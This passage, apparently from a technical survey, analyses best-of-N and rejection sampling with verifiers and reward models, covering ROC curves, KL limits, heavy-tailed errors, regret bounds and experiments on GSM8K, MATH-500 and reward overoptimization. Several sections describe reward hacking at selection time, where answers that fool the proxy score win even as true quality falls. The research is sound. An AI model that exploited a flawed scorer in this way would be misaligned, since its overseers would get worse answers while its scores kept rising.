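Rejection sampling has the advantage because, with an average of N candidates, it returns only answers from the top 1/N of the generator's output. With eight candidates, there is a 34% chance that none is in the top eighth, and best-of-N then has to return a lower-ranked answer, while rejection sampling would keep drawing. At other times several candidates are in the top eighth, and best-of-N discards all but one of them. On a concave curve, lower-ranked answers are no more likely to be correct than higher-ranked ones, so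 best-of-N cannot do better than rejection sampling. Curve B is not concave, and with eight candidates best-of-N does better there, by 0.30 to 0.25.

Rejection sampling from the top 1/N and best-of-N use equal computation but have different KL divergences from the generator. The divergence is log N for rejection sampling and log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N. For N = 8, these are 2.08 and 1.20.

Rejection sampling takes an unpredictable amount of compute. It also needs a score threshold, which best-of-N does not, and a threshold that suits one generator may not suit another. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the weaker 8B model. With the threshold reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did.

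One compromise is to draw answers until one reaches the score threshold, but stop after a fixed number of draws and return the best so far. Dorner and colleagues found that, with a cap of 25 draws, this matched the accuracy of best-of-25 on GSM8K and MATH-500 with far fewer draws on average. If the threshold is the verifier's highest possible score, stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy, since no later answer could score higher.

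### Tests with Qwen and Llama models

Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas on a few GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a generator and asked Qwen and Llama models, in some cases the generator itself, to reason about each answer and score it from 0 to 10. For one question, with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, the predicted accuracies were within one percentage point of the simulated ones. Rejection sampling beat best-of-N with both verifiers tested on that question, even though one of the ROC curves was not fully concave. They used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate selection, so the close match is stronger evidence that the mathematics is correct than that a curve estimated from a small sample would predict new results.

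On another question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for verifiers with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to N = 3 but diverged at larger N. Their curves were similar near the top-right corner but had different slopes at the origin.

The researchers then ran both rules on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. They limited rejection sampling to 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if none passed. On both test sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, but the gap closed as that number grew. On GSM8K, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter verifiers again performed equally well with few candidates but not with many. The theorems cover only single questions, so these results are separate evidence that the pattern holds for averages over a test set.

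### Why small trials say little about large N

Accuracy depends on how well the verifier rejects the worst answers when there are few candidates, and on how well it ranks the best answers when there are many. A verifier can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, results up to any fixed N are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0 or 1. Their proof changes the curve only in a narrow strip of width δ next to the vertical axis, which changes best-of-N accuracy by at most (1 − p)Nδ. If p = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, only the ranking of the top 0.1% of wrong answers changes, and accuracy with ten candidates moves by at most 0.8 points, which a small trial could easily miss. But as N grows, accuracy falls to 0 if those few wrong answers outrank every correct one, and rises to 1 if enough correct answers outrank them.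 If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline, but it could still level off or keep rising to 1.

This result shows what could happen, but forecasts over a short range can still be fairly accurate. Iyengar used two to six patches per task on SWE-bench Verified to predict how often the highest-scored patch out of up to 16 would be correct. A simple power law was off by 1.6 points on average, and a method based on estimated score distributions was off by 3.3.

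*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as generator and verifier in all 144 combinations, and compared the gain predicted from the verifier's error rates with the actual gain from rejection sampling. The predicted and actual gains correlated considerably more strongly with up to ten attempts than with up to three, which is expected if the formula for the predicted gain describes the large-compute limit.

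### How wrong answers can take over the top

Wrong answers can receive most of the highest scores even when correct answers score better on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Whether accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 depends on whether the area under the ROC curve exceeds 0.5. At large N, accuracy depends on whether correct or wrong candidates have more extreme high scores. As N grows, accuracy can therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

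If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, however small the difference. When correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, the typical highest scores of the two groups become equal at roughly

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the highest-scoring wrong answer is expected to catch up with the highest-scoring correct one at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates, although the area under the ROC curve only falls from 0.73 to 0.71. These estimates ignore the proportion of candidates that are correct, and wrong answers catch up sooner when correct ones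 are rare.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. This is only indirect evidence that ranking is unreliable among the highest scores, because variance describes the whole distribution, while selection picks the answer with the highest score.

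### When selection must stay close to the generator

An operator may also want to limit how far selection changes the generator's output. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse this case for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, which corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve. They require the average of q(y)/p(y) over the returned answers to be at most β, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after selection. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. At β = 1, selection cannot change the output distribution. If the generator answers correctly with probability p, returning a correct answer every time requires β to be at least 1/p, which is 5 when p = 0.2.

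With a perfect verifier, the best achievable accuracy is p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. An imperfect verifier falls short of this by

shortfall = (best accuracy − p) × (1 − αJ),

where J = t − f is Youden's index, a standard measure of a yes-or-no test, and α depends on β, p and the share s of answers that the verifier accepts. The formula applies to a modified form of rejection sampling that sometimes returns a rejected answer to stay within the limit. The table applies it to curve A with a threshold that accepts the top band, and to curve B with one that accepts the top two bands.

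| β | Best accuracy | Shortfall, A | Shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 10.4 or more | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The paper divides this pattern into three regimes. While β is below both 1/p and 1/s, the shortfall grows because the best achievable accuracy rises faster than the actual accuracy. Between 1/p and 1/s, the outcome depends on the verifier. Verifier A accepts 9.6% of answers, fewer than the 20% that are correct, and its shortfall shrinks because loosening the limit lets the system rely more on the accepted answers. Verifier B accepts 38%, including many wrong answers, and its shortfall keeps growing. Once β exceeds both values, the limit no longer has any effect, and the shortfall is one minus the accept-or-reject ceiling. Because of the wrong answers it accepts, B ends up with a much larger shortfall than A,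 even though its Youden's index is higher (0.42 against 0.38).

In tests with Qwen models, Mukherjee and colleagues found the predicted three regimes. With Qwen3-1.7B and a loose limit, the procedure needed about 8 candidates on average with the imperfect verifier and about 6 with the true labels. They recommend methods based on rejection sampling when the limit is tight and best-of-N when it is loose. The limit here is on how far the output may move, so this recommendation does not contradict the advantage of rejection sampling at equal computation. To apply the method, an operator must also know what share of answers the verifier accepts for each prompt, which is usually unknown in advance.

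## Why true quality can fall as the selected score rises

The true quality of many answers, such as summaries or advice, is a matter of degree and can be placed on a scale. The reward model's score is then the sum of that quality and an error. Whether extra candidates help depends on whether high quality or large errors account for the highest scores.

### Normally distributed quality and error

Suppose that the quality of the generator's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σq. The error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σe, and is independent of quality. The score is then normal with standard deviation √(σq² + σe²). Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for N = 16 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The winner of best-of-N has

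expected score = m(N) × √(σq² + σe²).

Only part of this is quality. Among answers with score s, the average quality is s × σq²/(σq² + σe²), the standard formula for regression to the mean. Multiplying the expected score by the same fraction gives

expected quality = m(N) × σq² / √(σq² + σe²).

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 and N = 16, the winner's score is 2.50 above average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

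| σe (with σq = 1) | Score, N = 16 | Quality, N = 16 | Score, N = 1,000 | Quality, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

Such noise wastes computation but never makes quality fall, because a fixed share of every gain in score is a gain in quality. When σe is 1, it takes almost 100 candidates to reach the quality that a perfect verifier gets from 16. Yano and colleagues show a similar slowdown for answers that are either right or wrong. The chance of failure falls exponentially as N grows with a perfect verifier, but only roughly as a power of N with normally distributed scores, even in cases where it eventually approaches zero.

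### One overrated answer in 500

Now add a flaw to the reward model with σe = 1. One answer in 500 is poor, with a quality of −1, but contains something that earns it the top score. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever there is one among the candidates. The chance that there is none is 0.998^N, so

expected quality = 0.998^N × m(N)/√2 − (1 − 0.998^N).

| Candidates | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Quality without the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
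|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 3.2% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 9.5% | 1.59 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 33% | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2.29 | −0.56 |

True quality peaks at about 50 candidates, and beyond about 580 the selected answer is worse on average than a random one. The peak comes long before 500 candidates, the number at which a batch contains one flawed answer on average. At 50 candidates, selecting a flawed answer instead of the ordinary winner lowers quality by 2.6 points, while doubling the number of candidates would improve the ordinary winner by only 0.18.

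The flaw would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test. The reward model ranks 75.0% of random pairs of answers correctly without the flaw and 74.8% with it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if two reward models differ only in the average quality of their top-scoring share δ of answers, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible quality. For δ = 1/500, this limit is 0.8% of the range with four candidates but 86% with 1,000.

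### When a rise must turn into a fall

Let u again be an answer's position in the generator's score ranking, from 0 to 1, which has density N·u^(N−1) for the winner of best-of-N. If Q(u) is the average quality of answers at position u, then

expected quality = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1.

Increasing N makes answers above position e^(−1/N) in the score ranking more likely to be returned and all others less likely. At N = 50, the answers that become more likely are the top 2% by score. True quality therefore starts to fall once the average quality of this top group, suitably weighted, is below that of the answers it displaces.

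Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than Q(u). If Q(u) never decreases as u rises, adding candidates never lowers average quality. If Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak, at a finite N. If best-of-2 is also better than a single sample, the curve must rise and then fall.

Khalaf and colleagues had earlier stated a broader theorem. They concluded that, for best-of-N and some related methods, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. By their account, it rises and then falls when quality increases with the score at low scores and decreases with it at high scores.

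The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that, in the example above, one answer in a million is excellent and scores higher than even the flawed ones. Expected quality then rises until about N = 50, falls below zero, and rises again as N approaches a million, so it changes direction twice. Limiting quality to a range such as −4 to 4 would not change this.

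The slopes at the two ends are also not enough to identify the pattern. Suppose Q(u) rises from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of positions and then falls steadily back to 0. Average quality is 0.50 for a single sample but only 0.37 for best-of-2, so it does not rise initially, even though the slopes have the signs that the theorem associates with an initial rise. Both problems disappear if Q(u) has a single peak and best-of-2 has higher average quality than a single sample.

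### Light and heavy tails

The highest scores can be mostly error even when a reward model has no distinct flaw like the one in 500. This happens if very large errors are much more common than very high quality. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a distribution whose density falls as 1/x⁴ has a heavy tail.

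If an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an error, and both are standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality stays normal but the density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. An extreme score is therefore evidence of high quality when both distributions have light tails, but mainly evidence of an extreme error when the error is heavy-tailed.

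Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general condition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They mainly study reinforcement learning, but two of their theorems concern selecting answers whose score exceeds a threshold, as rejection sampling does. Both theorems assume that error is independent of quality.

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of the selected answers returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. "Sufficiently lighter" means that, for some p above 1, t^p × P(quality > t) becomes negligible compared with P(error > t). The theorem also needs a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, which includes power laws and the lognormal distribution.
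- If P(error > t + 1) becomes negligible compared with P(error > t), and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Normally distributed errors meet this condition.

In the heavy-tailed case, the score can rise indefinitely while the quality of the selected answers falls back to that of randomly chosen ones.

Gui and colleagues obtain the corresponding result for best-of-N when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it.

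| Tail of the error | Example | Expected quality as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | Normal | Approaches the highest possible quality |
| Exponential | Laplace | Levels off between the average and the highest |
| Heavier than exponential | Student's t | Returns to the generator's average |

The middle case can be described with the ROC curves of the previous section. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct, that correct answers have 1 point added to their score, and that the error has a Laplace distribution with scale 1. At the top of the range, the density of this distribution falls by a factor of e for every extra point, so a given score is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, and accuracy levels off at 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%.

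Quality may begin to fall only beyond the number of candidates tested. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates and errors drawn from Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six levels of correlation between score and quality. With 30, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually return to the average. Errors can therefore be heavy-tailed even when quality rises over the whole tested range.

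The limited evidence on actual reward models suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average text, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-N would practically never find it. Scores on random token sequences were harder to interpret. These tests measured the score, not the error, and used small and medium-sized models that are now old.

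### Errors that depend on quality

Even when errors have light tails, true quality can fall as the score rises if some kinds of answer have noisier scores than others. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all others receive none, so the score is unbiased at every level of quality. Answers that score 2 have an average quality of about 0.9, but those that score 4 average about 0.3, because more than 99% of them come from the noisy middle group.

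Gui and colleagues generalise this to normal errors whose standard deviation varies with quality. As N grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches the level at which scores are noisiest. If the poorest answers are the noisiest, best-of-N ends up worse than random selection. In one simulation, quality fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak, to below the average. In another setting where quality fell, the reward model still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Yano and colleagues find the same effect with only two levels of quality, where wrong answers win at large N if their scores are more spread out.

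In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. They find that when both are light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. The examples above show that this cannot hold for every form of dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with light-tailed quality and heavy-tailed error in which quality falls.

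Real errors probably do depend on quality, since the features that a reward model overrates may themselves make answers worse. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they suggest this dependence as the explanation for the falls in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in their overoptimization experiments.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

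According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise, as in the normal case above. In the extremal kind, the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values of the measure, as with the one overrated answer in 500.

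Causal failures arise when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it, for instance by telling the generator to write longer answers because good answers tend to be long. Adversarial failures require a person or a trained system to produce answers designed to score well. Best-of-N with a fixed generator does neither, since it only chooses among answers the generator would have produced anyway. Its failures are therefore either regressional, which only reduces the gain in quality, or extremal, which can turn the gain into a loss.

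### A bound based on the average squared error

The results so far assume a particular pattern of errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what one can guarantee for a single prompt knowing only the average size of the errors. Both quality and score lie between 0 and a maximum R. The error of the reward model is

ε² = average of (score − quality)² over the generator's answers.

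They compare best-of-N with a better way of answering, called the comparator, such as a hypothetical system that always returns one of the generator's best 1% of answers. The regret is the comparator's average quality minus that of the selected answers. If the generator produces answer y with probability p(y) and the comparator with probability p*(y), the coverage coefficient is

C = average of p*(y)/p(y) over the comparator's answers.

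It measures how rare the comparator's answers are in the generator's output. For a comparator that samples from the best 1%, the ratio is always 100, so C = 100. Once N exceeds a multiple of C × log(R/ε), the regret of best-of-N is, up to a constant factor, at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term, which falls as N grows, covers the risk that none of the candidates is as good as the comparator's answers. The second covers the risk of selecting an overrated answer. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the average squared error among the selected answers is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N.

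The second term is largest relative to the actual loss when the reward model's errors are spread out, and closest to it when they are concentrated on the answers where they do the most harm. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the worst case is roughly a reward model that scores 99% of answers exactly right but overrates the other 1% by 0.5, enough to rank them above the rest. Its average squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is ε².

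The best N balances the two terms. Up to a constant, it is

N = (R × C × log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3),

and the regret is then at most about (R × C × ε² × log(R/ε))^(1/3). The table shows the shape of the bound for R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| N | Term that falls | Term that grows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
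| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No procedure can avoid regret altogether, because different versions of true quality are consistent with the same scores, and sampling more answers doesn't reveal which is right. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection algorithm there are cases with a regret of at least ¼ × ε√C. In the example, ε√C is 0.03, compared with 0.20 for best-of-N at its best N. Halving ε halves the lower limit but reduces the best-of-N bound by only 37%. At least part of this gap is real, because for every N there are cases where best-of-N has a regret of the order of ε^(2/3) even though C is small. A more cautious selection rule in the same paper reaches the lower limit, up to a constant factor.

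Best-of-N does better if p*(y)/p(y) is bounded for every answer and not just on average. The maximum ratio can be much larger than the average. Suppose the comparator takes 99.9% of its answers from a group that makes up half of the generator's output, and 0.1% from a group that makes up one millionth of it. The average ratio is about 3, but the maximum is 1,000. If C∞ is the maximum, the falling term becomes R × exp(−N/C∞), which shrinks so fast that a moderate N is enough. With the best N, the regret is then of order ε√C∞, up to a logarithmic factor.

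When answers are either right or wrong, the natural comparator is the generator restricted to its correct answers. If the generator's accuracy is p, the comparator is 1/p times as likely as the generator to give each correct answer. The average and maximum of this ratio are therefore equal, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for such questions.

These bounds describe worst cases and do not predict when quality will fall. In the normal case above, ε√N grows without limit while quality keeps improving. The average squared error measures how large the errors are but not whether they occur among the highest scores. The formula for the best N is also hard to apply because an operator rarely knows ε or C for an individual prompt.

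### A different measure of success

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. The new paper, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, changes three assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average quality | High win rate against a random answer from the generator |
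| Reward model error | Average squared difference between score and quality | Share of random pairs ranked wrongly |
| Coverage | Average of p*(y)/p(y) | Share of the comparator's probability above M times the generator's |

The win rate is the probability that the selected answer is better than a random one, with ties counting half. Sriraman and Block argue that this measure suits open-ended tasks, where the available data are usually comparisons and a numerical "true quality" may not exist. They also object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score changes the error but not which candidate wins. The share of wrongly ranked pairs, here called e, depends only on the ranking.

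The new coverage measure, E(M), is the average of max(p*(y)/p(y) − M, 0) over the generator's answers, where p*(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the comparator and the generator. It gives the share of the comparator's probability that selection cannot reproduce if it can make an answer at most M times as likely. For a comparator that samples from the best 1% of the generator's answers, E(M) is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero once M reaches 100.

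Up to a constant factor, the loss in win rate relative to the comparator is at most

N × e × log(1/e) + E(N/log(1/e)).

Again one term grows with N and the other falls, but here no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there are cases where the loss is at least on the order of M × e + E(M), with M chosen to make this sum as small as possible. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N still gets worse if N is too large, and the paper proposes a variant that avoids this.

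The two papers are consistent because a win rate ignores how bad the losing answers are. In the one-in-500 example, best-of-50 has a win rate of a little over 82%. If the flawed answers have a quality of −100 instead of −1, the win rate falls only to 81%, but average quality drops from 1.34 to −8.1. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that if quality is unbounded, the loss in average quality can be arbitrarily large even when the share of wrongly ranked pairs is small. Win rate is a reasonable goal when a bad answer does little more harm than a mediocre one, but not when a rare answer could do serious harm.

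When answers are either right or wrong, maximizing the win rate also maximizes accuracy, because the win rate is ½ + (a − p)/2, where a is the accuracy after selection and p is the accuracy before it. Both papers find best-of-N close to optimal in this case.

Even for win rates, the result is more informative about how best-of-N compares with other methods than about how well it performs. The reward model in the one-in-500 example ranks about 25% of pairs wrongly. At that error rate, N × e reaches 1 with four candidates, and the bound then guarantees nothing because a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. Yet the actual win rate is 81% with 16 candidates and higher still with 50, before falling to 27% with 1,000.

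## How quality changed with the number of samples in experiments

In theory, true quality can keep rising, level off or fall as the number of candidates grows. Researchers have observed all three, in some cases with the same reward model on different tasks. One of the earliest measurements, on school mathematics, included a decline.

### The first decline on school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and a trained verifier for them. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model of the same size to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

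On the test problems, accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The training data would have contained few of these. A wrong solution that the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 100 and about a 33% chance in a set of 400.

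Selection was still useful despite the decline. With 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit, the 6-billion-parameter models did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

The paper also tested a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. The vote worked best when limited to the top three to five of 100 candidates, or to about the top 30 (roughly 1%) of 3,200. One overrated solution can decide such a vote only if other high-scoring solutions share its final answer.

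### A reward model in place of human raters

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key like GSM8K's, so plotting the quality of answers against the number of samples would require a very large number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system.

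Gao and colleagues used a model with 1.2 billion parameters to generate pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used each proxy to select answers and recorded those answers' gold scores.

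The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves closely followed

gain in gold score = d(α − βd).

The gain is measured from the average score of a single answer, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between proxies. α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. The gain reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β.

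The table shows the shape of the law for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is very broad because d grows only as the square root of log N. Going from 148 candidates to 60,000 takes about 400 times the computation and loses a third of the gain. The best N is also very sensitive to the constants. If β were 0.20, it would rise from about 150 candidates to about 1,400. But an operator who still stopped at 150 would lose only 4% of the possible gain, so under this law a rough estimate of the best N is usually good enough.

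Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, but it covers only d up to about 3.2. The formula predicts that quality falls without limit as d grows, so it cannot hold indefinitely if quality has a lower limit.

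The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell, so an operator who saw only the proxy's scores could not have seen the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unusual answers on which the proxy is unreliable, which is the extremal effect described in the previous section.

### Effects of model size and data

With the amount of training data held constant, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for one size of reward model from results for others.

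More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size ranked answers little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. The constants did not follow a clean formula as the amount of data changed. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold scores with 1,000 candidates, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak.

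Before selection, a generator with 6 billion parameters gave better answers than one with 1.2 billion, and selection improved its answers less. But the gold score peaked and began to decline at almost the same KL divergence for both generators, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only two generators, so there could still be a trend over a wider range of sizes.

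### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best amount of selection depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a mathematical model and a larger experiment to address this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

In the model, there is a large set of possible answers. Their quality is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and may move the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K. Two separate limits then apply to the average gain in quality:

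- Even with perfect knowledge of quality, a divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer. No procedure can therefore do better than to return the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n).

Together, the limits give

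gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more selection cannot help because the comparisons do not contain enough information to guide it. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes close to this bound. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, and its gain approaches σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and p√(2M) are large. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy.

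These results determine the possible gain much more precisely than they determine the best number of candidates. Suppose M = 300,000 and, for simplicity, p = 1. The largest achievable gain is then between about 3.6σ and 5.2σ, but the corresponding divergences are those of best-of-N with about 2,100 and 1.6 million candidates. In general, the number of candidates that the data can support grows at a rate between √M and M, so ten times as many comparisons would support about three to ten times as many candidates.

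Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The prompts came from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and about a third concerned coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt. They tested selection from up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached with any number of candidates.

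For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. More data still helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

The square root is less certain than the logarithm. For the same proxy, a curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the curve in the square root of log M. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured the square root. When random noise reversed about a third of the training labels, the logarithmic pattern remained, but log M fitted slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy.

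The experiment also supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the mathematical model, comparisons give information only about the answers being compared. But the proxies ranked new answers to new prompts, so they must have generalised from features that the training and test answers share. The mathematical model represents this generalisation only crudely, through p.

### One reward model as the truth for another

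Using a gold model makes it practical to evaluate a million answers, but it hides some errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. The curves don't show the mismatch between the gold model and what people want. If both models overrate confident answers, for example, selecting the more confident answer counts as an improvement. Reward models often share such errors, so true quality could peak at fewer samples than the gold score does. Aouad and colleagues used gold and proxy models from different families, which may reduce this problem, though similar training data could still give the models similar errors.

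The gold model may also be least reliable when the number of samples is large. The answer selected from thousands of candidates is unusual, and its gold score can be wrong for the same reasons as its proxy score. A falling gold score shows that the two models disagree about the selected answers, but it does not measure how much worse a human reader would find them.

In other respects, the design favours the proxies. They were trained on answers from the same generator whose answers they later ranked, whereas operators often apply a reward model to a generator that did not produce its training data. Their training labels were either perfectly consistent or wrong at random, but human raters make systematic mistakes, which more data does not average out.

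Estimates at the largest N are also based on few observations. Researchers usually draw one large pool of answers per prompt and average the results of selecting from random subsets of N answers. There are many possible subsets when N is small, but Aouad and colleagues' pools held 8,192 answers, so at N = 8,192 the only subset is the whole pool. Their result at that point therefore depends on 128 selected answers, one per prompt.

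### Recent declines on problems with known answers

Researchers don't need a gold model to measure quality on problems with known answers. On such problems, they have found that the best number of samples ranges from one to several hundred.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured large declines in quality with a small generator, Llama 3.2 3B, and up to 512 candidates. Their main reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project from 2023. BIG-Bench Hard, the third test set in the table, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

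| Test set | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

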